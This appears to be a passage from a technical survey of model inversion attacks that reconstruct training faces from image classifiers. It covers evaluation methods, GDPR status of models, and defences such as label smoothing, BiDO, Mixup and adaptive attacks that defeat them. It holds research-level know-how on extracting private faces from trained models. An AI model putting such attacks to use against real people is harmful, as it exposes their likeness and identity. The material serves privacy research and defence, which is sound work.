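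In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) keep the evaluation classifier and add vision-language models to it. They train the classifier on data the target model never used, which reduces one of the similarities Ho and colleagues object to.

A vision-language model writes a caption for each reconstruction. The pipeline then tests whether the captions reveal the name of the class, and whether a vision-language model can pick the right label for the image itself. Another test adds the reconstructions to the evaluation classifier's training data and measures how well the resulting classifier performs the target model's task. The overall risk is the average of these three scores and ordinary attack accuracy, and anything above 65% counts as high.

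In tests on ten everyday object classes, the evaluation classifier scored reconstructions from a VGG16 lowest of the three target models. The VGG16 still had the highest overall risk because the vision-language models identified its classes so well. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight each score gets. The method also suits broad categories such as "tank" better than faces, because knowing that a picture shows a woman with dark hair does not identify her.

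### What studies with human judges measure

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues asked people to pick the target from a set of photographs, which tests recognition directly. In many later studies, participants only choose which of two reconstructions looks more like the target. Nguyen and colleagues showed five real photographs of each of 50 people beside one face from LOKT and one from BREP-MI. Participants chose LOKT's face 64% of the time. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) used the same design with 20 participants, who chose the face from its query-only attack over the one from RLB-MI 74% of the time.

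Such preferences can rank attacks but don't show whether either face is recognisable, because participants have to choose even if both are poor. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) compares defences in a similar way, by asking which of three reconstructions looks least like the target. Image quality can also influence the choice. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* notes that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk tend to favour the more realistic image when asked about similarity.

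*DiffMI* (2025) tests recognition by giving ten participants two tasks. In one, they decide whether a reconstruction and a photograph show the same person. In the other, they pick the target from a pool of candidates.

Standard image measures only partly agree with human judgments of privacy leakage. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compares several such measures with human judgments across 14 target models. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in ranking, was 0.56 for FID, the best of the measures, and 0.29 for SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. If there are no ties, this means that FID ordered 78% of pairs of models the same way as the human judges, and SSIM about 65%, where chance would give 50%.

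### The same images scored by two evaluators

An evaluation classifier can also miss a likeness that people would notice. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by scoring the same reconstructions with two versions of the Inception-v3 network. They trained one in the usual way and the other by adversarial training, which uses images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. A network trained this way has to rely on robust features, which survive such changes and tend to be visible to people, such as the shape of the face.

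The images came from the standard Plug & Play attack on ResNet-152 models, some of which Smith and colleagues had also trained adversarially. (The paper's stronger, adaptive attacks are a separate experiment.)

| Target model | FaceScrub, standard evaluator | FaceScrub, robust evaluator | CelebA, standard evaluator | CelebA, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
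| Adversarial training, smaller changes | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, larger changes | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On FaceScrub, which model appears to leak more depends on the evaluator. The undefended model leaks almost twice as much as the one trained on larger changes when measured with the standard evaluator, but about half as much when measured with the robust one.

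Smith and colleagues suggest that each evaluator responds best to the kind of feature it uses. An undefended model partly uses patterns that people can't see. The generator may reproduce those patterns, and the standard evaluator may recognise them in a face that doesn't look like the target. Reconstructions from an adversarially trained model should contain more visible facial structure, some of which the standard evaluator may not detect.

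Neither evaluator is the ground truth. The robust one is less accurate on real photographs, at 93.3% against 96.9% on FaceScrub and 83.4% against 91.2% on CelebA. It also shares its training method with the models to which it gives high leakage scores, so the evaluator and those models might share weaknesses as well as useful features. A third measure is the distance to the private photographs in the features of a separate face recogniser. On FaceScrub, this distance is 0.81 for the undefended model and 0.85 for the one trained on larger changes, a small difference that doesn't support the large gap found by either evaluator.

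The fall from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended FaceScrub model is consistent with Ho and colleagues' test of the same attack on an undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152, where the score fell from 87% with the standard classifier to 30% with Gemini. Results from two quite different evaluators therefore suggest that the standard score is too high in this setting. On CelebA, however, the robust evaluator gave the undefended model a slightly higher score than the standard one did, so researchers cannot apply a single correction to all published results.

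### Who could carry out an attack and what harm it could do

The strongest attacks need a copy of the model. Employees, business partners and thieves could have one, as could anyone who downloads a published model. Shumaker and colleagues consider a military case in which an enemy captures equipment containing a classifier and tries to find out what the classifier's training images showed.

An and colleagues tested two commercial face-recognition services, Microsoft's Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded photographs of eight people from a research collection to create recognisers, then attacked these using only queries. The services matched every reconstruction to the intended person, and a different model matched more than half of them correctly. This shows the attack can work on a commercial product, but the researchers had set up the recognisers themselves and knew whose faces they could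 recognise. There seems to be no documented case of anyone outside research using model inversion to expose a person's face.

The benchmarks use celebrities, whose faces are already public. An attacker who knows a target's name can often find a photograph online with far less effort than a model inversion attack takes. The attack matters more when the person has no public photographs, or when being in the training data is itself sensitive, as with a police watchlist or a clinic's patients.

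If a class is labeled only with a number, the attacker still has to find out whose face was reconstructed. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) examines that step for faces reconstructed from stored feature vectors. A matching system proposed five real photographs for each reconstruction, and 200 participants tried to pick out the right person. The paper concludes that manual identification is a real threat.

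An and colleagues warn that an attacker might also use a reconstruction to get past a face-recognition lock. The face may not need to look like the person at all for this to work. An image that Ho and colleagues would count as a false positive reveals little about someone's appearance, but it might still fool the system it came from if the attacker can present it to the camera without losing the patterns the system relies on.

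### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people. The private photographs clearly fall under it, but it is less obvious whether a model trained on them does. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

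The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The two conditions correspond roughly to white-box and black-box access, and the Board includes model inversion among the attacks that developers should test for.

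The opinion covers probabilistic extraction as well as the recovery of exact copies, and the Board recognises that information from the training data can remain in a model's parameters in a different form. A recognisable likeness of person 412 could therefore be enough to show that the model isn't anonymous. A face recogniser might fail the anonymity test even without an inversion attack, because the Board does not regard a model as anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about the people in its training set.

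If a model isn't anonymous, whoever stores or shares it needs a legal basis for doing so and has to protect it as personal data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can impose fines, restrict the model's use or, in some cases, order its deletion. Each decision depends on the circumstances, including who has access to the model. A model that anyone can download needs stronger protection against extraction than one that only a few employees can use.

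In the later case of *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. Their status can depend on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. The case was about written comments passed to a consultancy, not AI models. By the same reasoning, a face recogniser would be personal data for the company that keeps the list of names, but a recipient without the list might argue that it is not personal data for them. That argument would be weak if the recipient could reconstruct a face and match it to a named photograph online.

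## Defences that change the outputs the attacker relies on

A model that recognises faces accurately has to hold information about them, which an attacker can use. Zhang and colleagues proved in their GMI paper that the more the private features of a face help a model predict whose face it is, the more an ideal attacker can learn about those features from the model.

The theorem divides an image into a sensitive part s, such as the eyes and nose, and a remainder r that the attacker may already have. The predictive power of s for person k is

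U = E[log T_k(s, r) − log T_k(r)]

The average is over real images of person k, and T_k(r) is the probability T gives that person from the remainder alone. An ideal attacker combines T's output with a prior p(s | r), learned from public images:

p_T(s | k, r) = T_k(s, r) · p(s | r) / T_k(r)

The attacker's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and this estimate, which is the average of log p(s | k, r) − log p_T(s | k, r) over real images. When two models are compared, the true distribution and the prior cancel, leaving

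KL_1 − KL_2 = U_2 − U_1

Suppose faces a and b are equally common in public and person k always looks like a. Model 1 gives person k a probability of 0.9 for face a and 0.1 for face b, so the attacker is 90% sure of a. Model 2 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the attacker is only 60% sure. Predictive power is 0.406 lower for model 2 than for model 1 (0.182 against 0.588), and the attacker's error is higher by the same amount (0.511 against 0.105).

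The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good prior and calculates the whole distribution, whereas a real search returns a few images and may get stuck. A defence can therefore lower attack accuracy either by removing information about faces from the model, which reduces the model's predictive power, or by leaving the information there and making the search fail. The second approach reduces predictive power less but protects only until someone finds a better search.

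Zhang and colleagues also tested the link between a model's predictive power and its leakage. They raised predictive power in several ways, such as training on more images per class, and GMI generally did better as predictive power rose. Earlier theory had instead tied leakage to overfitting. They explain the disagreement by that theory's different assumptions about the attacker, who already knows the true joint distribution of images and labels and wants to learn about one particular training set.

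### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-known formal guarantee for training data. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one record can change these probabilities by a factor of at most about 1.1. The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

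Zhang and colleagues found it hard to train a useful face recogniser this way, so they used handwritten digits instead. The target models were small networks trained on the digits 0 to 4, with ε between 0.1 and about 10, and the attacker started from digits with the centre blacked out. GMI beat the control that used only public data at every setting, even ε = 0.1. Tightening the guarantee from ε of about 1 to 0.1 improved the attack's results.

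Differential privacy hides whether one record was in the training set, while a model inversion attacker looks for what the records of a class have in common. Limiting what the model learns from single images may push it towards those common features. For a person with 30 photographs, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per photograph weakens to ε = 3 for all 30 together, so adding or removing them all could change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to about 20.

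The explanation is more convincing than the experiment. Each digit has thousands of training images, so noise that hides one of them barely affects the class. With only 30 photographs per person, the same noise could hide much more of the face, but it would probably also ruin the recogniser.

### Training methods meant to limit leakage

Most other defences also change how the developer trains the model. The mutual information defence (MID) penalises mutual information between an image and the features T computes from it. Bilateral dependency optimisation (BiDO) has a similar aim but uses two extra terms:

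L = L_CE + λ_x Σ_j HSIC(X, Z_j) − λ_y Σ_j HSIC(Z_j, Y)

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, X stands for the images, Y for their labels and Z_j for the features at layer j. The first extra term makes the features depend less on the image, and the second makes them depend more on the label. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures dependence by applying nonlinear functions φ and ψ to the two quantities and taking the squared size of their covariance:

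HSIC(X, Z) = ‖E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)]E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ‖²

It is zero when X and Z are independent.

TL-DMI uses transfer learning to limit how many parameters can hold private information. The developer starts from a network trained on public images, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. MIDRE erases random patches of the training photographs, so T trains on incomplete faces.

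In Trap-MID, the developer trains T to assign any image containing a certain pattern to a certain person. A search for that person can then reach a high score by producing the pattern, without finding the person's face.

### Positive and negative label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the labels on the training photographs. With C classes and smoothing factor α, the label becomes

y_smooth = (1 − α) · y + α/C

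where y is 1 for the correct person and 0 for everyone else. With four people and α = 0.2, the label (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Developers often do this to improve accuracy. With α = −0.2 it becomes (1.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05), which is no longer a probability distribution. The cross-entropy loss then has no lower limit, because training can keep reducing it by pushing the other three probabilities closer to zero.

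*Be Careful What You Smooth For* illustrates the effect with points in a plane. A simple attack moved a point until the classifier was 95% confident that it belonged to the target class. With an ordinary classifier, this took 763 steps, and the point ended 3.23 units from the nearest training example. With positive smoothing, the attack took 3,113 steps, but the point ended within 0.65 units of a training example because the classifier was confident only near its training data. With negative smoothing, the attack stopped after 53 steps, far from the training data, because the classifier was confident almost everywhere.

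The same paper tested face recognisers with the Plug & Play attack, which uses a ready-made face generator.

| ResNet-152 | FaceScrub: test accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | CelebA: test accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |
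| MID | 91.1% | 92.0% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| BiDO | 87.1% | 45.4% | 79.9% | 63.7% |

Negative smoothing gives by far the most protection of these defences and lowers test accuracy by three or four points. However, it is less reliable than the table suggests. On FaceScrub, it lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 13% with 40 training photographs per person, but only from 43% to 33% with ten. On a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, attack accuracy fell only from 76% to 73%.

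Negative label smoothing hinders the attack mostly during the search. On ordinary models, the gradient points in much the same direction from one step to the next, but with negative smoothing it keeps changing direction and sometimes reverses, whichever of two losses the attack uses. The attack also picks worse starting faces. These findings suggest that the search is failing, but don't show that the model holds less information about faces.

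### Testing whether less dependence means less leakage

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are all based on the idea that a model leaks less if it depends less on its training images. Torp and colleagues tested that idea in three ways on FaceScrub.

In the defended models measured first, BiDO hadn't lowered HSIC, even though its loss penalises HSIC. Changing the penalty's weight lowered HSIC from about 74 to between 1 and 10 in the first three of the four layers measured, but attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

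The second test used a model that could only memorise. The researchers shuffled the labels on the training photographs, and a ResNet-152 still learned nearly all of them. The Plug & Play attack failed, with reconstructions much further from the private photographs than usual (a feature distance of 1.25 against 0.77). This is not very surprising, because after shuffling each class is a random mixture of people and has no typical face to find. The memorised photographs might still be vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

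In the third test, they deleted about 98% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The resulting model had a test accuracy of 91%, and the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. The attack succeeded only slightly more often, 63% of the time, against an undefended model that had about the same test accuracy because they stopped its training early. The remaining 2% or so of the pixels were evidently enough to distinguish the people, and the attacker's generator could fill in the rest of each face from public images.

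Together these tests make it unlikely that these defences work by reducing dependence, at least as researchers have measured it.

### Overconfidence on strangers' faces

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation for BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing in *Confidently Wrong*. They gave defended models photographs of people outside the training set and averaged the highest probability in each soft label. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. BiDO+ is BiDO with added training on strangers' faces to lower this probability, and Mixup trains on blended photographs.

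| Target model | Test accuracy | Confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.4% | 0.42 | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.5% | 0.60 | 49.4% |
| MIDRE | 90.6% | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Negative smoothing | 92.2% | 0.90 | 16.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.7% | 0.48 | 25.9% |
| Trap-MID | 93.1% | 0.35 | 70.4% |
| BiDO+ | 93.2% | 0.22 | 52.4% |
| Mixup | 94.6% | 0.27 | 10.9% |

They also trained eight versions each of BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing at different strengths. Within each method, the versions that were more confident on images of people outside the training set were harder to attack, with correlations between confidence and attack success of −0.91 to −0.96.

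The search starts from a stranger's face and changes it to raise T's confidence that it shows person k. On the undefended model, confidence is high only near person k, so the face grows more like that person as confidence rises. On the three overconfident models, large regions of the generator's latent space score close to 1 for person k. The search soon enters one of these regions, where the gradient shrinks and the face stops improving while it still looks like someone else. Zhang, Lan and colleagues call this premature saturation.

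To test the explanation, they varied the temperature, which changes a model's confidence but not its hard labels or test accuracy. Softening an overconfident model's outputs lowered its confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84% (the paper's introduction gives 24% instead of 29%). Sharpening an undefended model's outputs raised its confidence from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

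This is strong evidence that overconfidence hinders the attack, but it may not show how. The paper's attacks use the Poincaré loss, which depends only on each raw score's share of the total, and changing the temperature doesn't affect those shares. If the temperature tests also used that loss, the gradients were the same at every temperature. The effect would then have to come from the start and end of the attack, where the attacker ranks images by probability.

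Overconfidence also can't explain every defence. TL-DMI protects well even though its confidence is nearly normal. BiDO+ is far less confident on strangers than BiDO but almost as hard to attack, so most of BiDO's protection must come from something else. Overconfidence is a weak defence against attackers with white-box access, because they can soften the model's outputs themselves.

### The price in false matches

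A face recogniser that controls a door or checks a watchlist must reject people it doesn't know, usually by requiring a minimum confidence. Zhang, Lan and colleagues set the threshold so that each model accepted 95% of photographs of known people. The undefended model then accepted 19% of strangers, compared with 23% for the model trained with BiDO, 28% with MIDRE and 98% with negative smoothing.

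BiDO worsens performance by only a few points, while negative smoothing worsens it severely at this threshold. Even so, the model with negative smoothing still ranks a known person above a stranger about 94% of the time, about as often as the undefended model does (93%). A stricter threshold would keep out more strangers but also reject more of the people the model should recognise.

### What overconfidence would do to KED-MI

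Overconfidence should also weaken the case for KED-MI's entropy term, which uses T's confidence as a sign that a face resembles the private photographs. If T is also confident on strangers, low entropy no longer distinguishes their faces from those in the private photographs. This is an inference, because Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested only the Plug & Play attack and PPDG-MI, which retunes a ready-made generator.

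The soft labels on public photographs would also carry less detail. For example, the stranger's soft label of (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) has an entropy of 1.07. Multiplying all the raw scores by four changes the label to roughly (0.918, 0.081, 0.001, 0.0001), with an entropy of 0.29. Persons 3 and 4 then have almost no influence on KED-MI's discriminator, and the entropy term has much less left to reduce.

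Sharpening the probabilities does not remove their detail if the attacker receives enough decimal places, because the attacker can soften them again. Rounding them to two places would remove the detail. Sharpening alone would not affect an attack that uses only hard labels, because it leaves those labels unchanged. Defences that retrain the model may also change its hard labels for people it was not trained on, so their effect on such attacks is harder to predict.

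Most of the evidence on these defences comes from white-box attacks whose generators were trained without the target model. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* also tests other attacks on small CelebA images, but its main results come from this same kind of attack. Results from such attacks are a poor guide to how well a defence would work against KED-MI or PLG-MI, which use the target model's outputs to train the generator.

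### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers usually test a defence with an attack whose settings were chosen for undefended models. Smith and colleagues tested how much of the reported protection remained when the attacker adjusted the search. They kept the target models and the generator the same and made two simple, general changes to how the Plug & Play attack optimises its images. The table gives attack accuracy on ResNet-152 models for the standard attack and for whichever of the standard and adapted versions scored highest.

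| Target model | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% → 87.6% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |

On FaceScrub, negative smoothing and Trap-MID lose most of their apparent protection under the adapted attack. The model defended with Trap-MID leaks more under this attack than the undefended model does under the standard one. According to Smith and colleagues, the earlier paper on negative smoothing missed the weakness because it tested similar changes only one at a time.

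The adapted attack also does better on measures that don't use the evaluation classifier, which suggests that its stronger search isn't just producing more images that fool that classifier. For negative smoothing on FaceScrub, an adversarially trained evaluator recognised 48% of the adapted attack's images, compared with 7% of the standard attack's. The images' distance from the private photographs, measured in the features of a separate face recogniser, fell from 1.22 to 0.80.

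Even under the strongest attack tested, TL-DMI leaks less than half as much as the undefended model on FaceScrub, and MID leaks about three fifths as much. These figures are lower limits on leakage, because the changes to the attack were generic and not designed for any one defence. The same changes made most results worse for another attack, IF-GMI, but raised its accuracy against negative smoothing from 9% to 53%.

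### Privacy and adversarial robustness

If these defences don't work by reducing dependence, the protection that remains must have another cause. Torp and colleagues think it comes from a shift towards non-robust features. These are patterns that help a model predict who a person is, but people can't see them and tiny pixel changes can destroy them. A model can use them to recognise person 412, but a reconstruction built from them need not look like that person. A model that relies on them is also easy to fool with adversarial examples.

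They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an adversary makes the worst possible change within a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.0005 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, robust accuracy on FaceScrub was 90% for an undefended ResNet-152 and 0% for TL-DMI. The inversion attack's accuracy was 88% against the undefended model and 19% against TL-DMI.

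Across 18 models, some undefended and others defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, a regression on ordinary and robust accuracy predicted attack accuracy with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing once robust accuracy was included. However, the regression may be overfitted, since it has five coefficients and only 18 models. It also did not fit defences that mainly disrupt gradients, such as negative smoothing and Trap-MID.

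To test for cause and effect, Torp and colleagues built a training method that deliberately favours non-robust features. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs a photograph of person 1 to look like person 2 to the model, then trains the model to answer "person 1" anyway. Their anti-adversarial training (AT-AT) does the reverse:

L = L(x, y) + λ · min over δ of L(x + δ, y′)

The first term of the loss trains the model to give the photograph x its correct label y. The second term uses a tiny change δ that makes the model classify the photograph as another person, y′, and trains the model to give that answer. Of ten models, a randomly chosen half were trained this way. Attack accuracy was 84% for the ordinary models and 6.5% for the others.

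The experiment shows that this training causes the drop under a standard attack. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks hardly changed the result, which was 5.8% on FaceScrub with or without the adaptations. However, the training also makes the model extremely fragile. Robust accuracy fell to 12% at a limit of 0.00001, which is hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Torp and colleagues nonetheless present AT-AT as a defence. They report better protection at higher test accuracy than seven other defences, and a developer can adjust λ to limit the fragility. In their later paper on adapted attacks, the same three researchers describe AT-AT as a tool for showing the trade-off, not as a practical defence.

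To test whether the relation holds more widely, Smith and colleagues fitted the regression to 16 models of the original kinds and used it to predict 32 others, including those with negative smoothing, Trap-MID, MIDRE, Mixup and ordinary adversarial training. The pseudo-R² on the 32 was 0.60 with the standard attack and evaluator, 0.66 with adapted attacks and 0.74 when they also used the adversarially trained evaluator. Some exceptions had apparently looked private only because the standard attack had failed on them.

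One possible reason robust accuracy is related to leakage is gradient alignment, which *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* links to leakage. Adversarially trained models have gradients that visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, which should help a search that uses a face generator. On FaceScrub, Smith and colleagues measured an alignment score of 0.42 for one of these models, compared with 0.14 for the undefended model. But alignment alone barely predicted leakage in the 32 held-out models (pseudo-R² of 0.09). Robust accuracy is so far the better warning sign, though all the evidence comes from two collections of celebrity faces and two network designs.

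### The dispute over Mixup

Mixup is a common training technique that might avoid this trade-off. It blends pairs of photographs and their labels:

x̃ = λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_j and ỹ = λ · y_i + (1 − λ) · y_j

Mixup with λ = 0.7 trains the model on an image that is 70% person 1 and 30% person 2, with the label (0.7, 0.3). Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that Mixup gave the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight tests, without raising the model's confidence on strangers. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, it lowered attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and test accuracy by less than two points. With positive label smoothing, which also softens the labels, attack accuracy was 86.3%, so blending the images seems to be essential.

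A month earlier, Smith and colleagues tested Mixup on the same kind of model. The standard attack reached 48.8% and an adapted one reached 90.6%. On CelebA, the figures were 25.6% and 66.8%.

However, the two teams tested Mixup at different strengths. Mixup draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and α controls how evenly it blends the photographs. Zhang, Lan and colleagues used α = 2.5, for which about 75% of blends contain at least a quarter of each photograph. Smith and colleagues used α = 0.4, for which only about 29% do, so many of their training images were close to ordinary photographs. The weaker blending also gave a more accurate recogniser, at 97.1% against 94.6%. The difference in blending could explain much of the gap between 10.9% and 48.8% under the standard attack.

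Neither team ran adapted attacks on the stronger setting, so the 90.6% result doesn't contradict the 10.9% result. There are two reasons to doubt that strong blending removes the information. First, Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that it shrinks the gradients the search follows, and Smith and colleagues overcame much of the protection from other defences that disrupt the search by changing the optimisation. Second, the strongly blended model kept a robust accuracy of 76% at a limit of 0.0005, compared with 85% for the undefended one. If the relation between privacy and robustness holds here, it should leak far more than 10.9%. If adapted attacks also fail on it, Mixup would be a practical counterexample to that relation.
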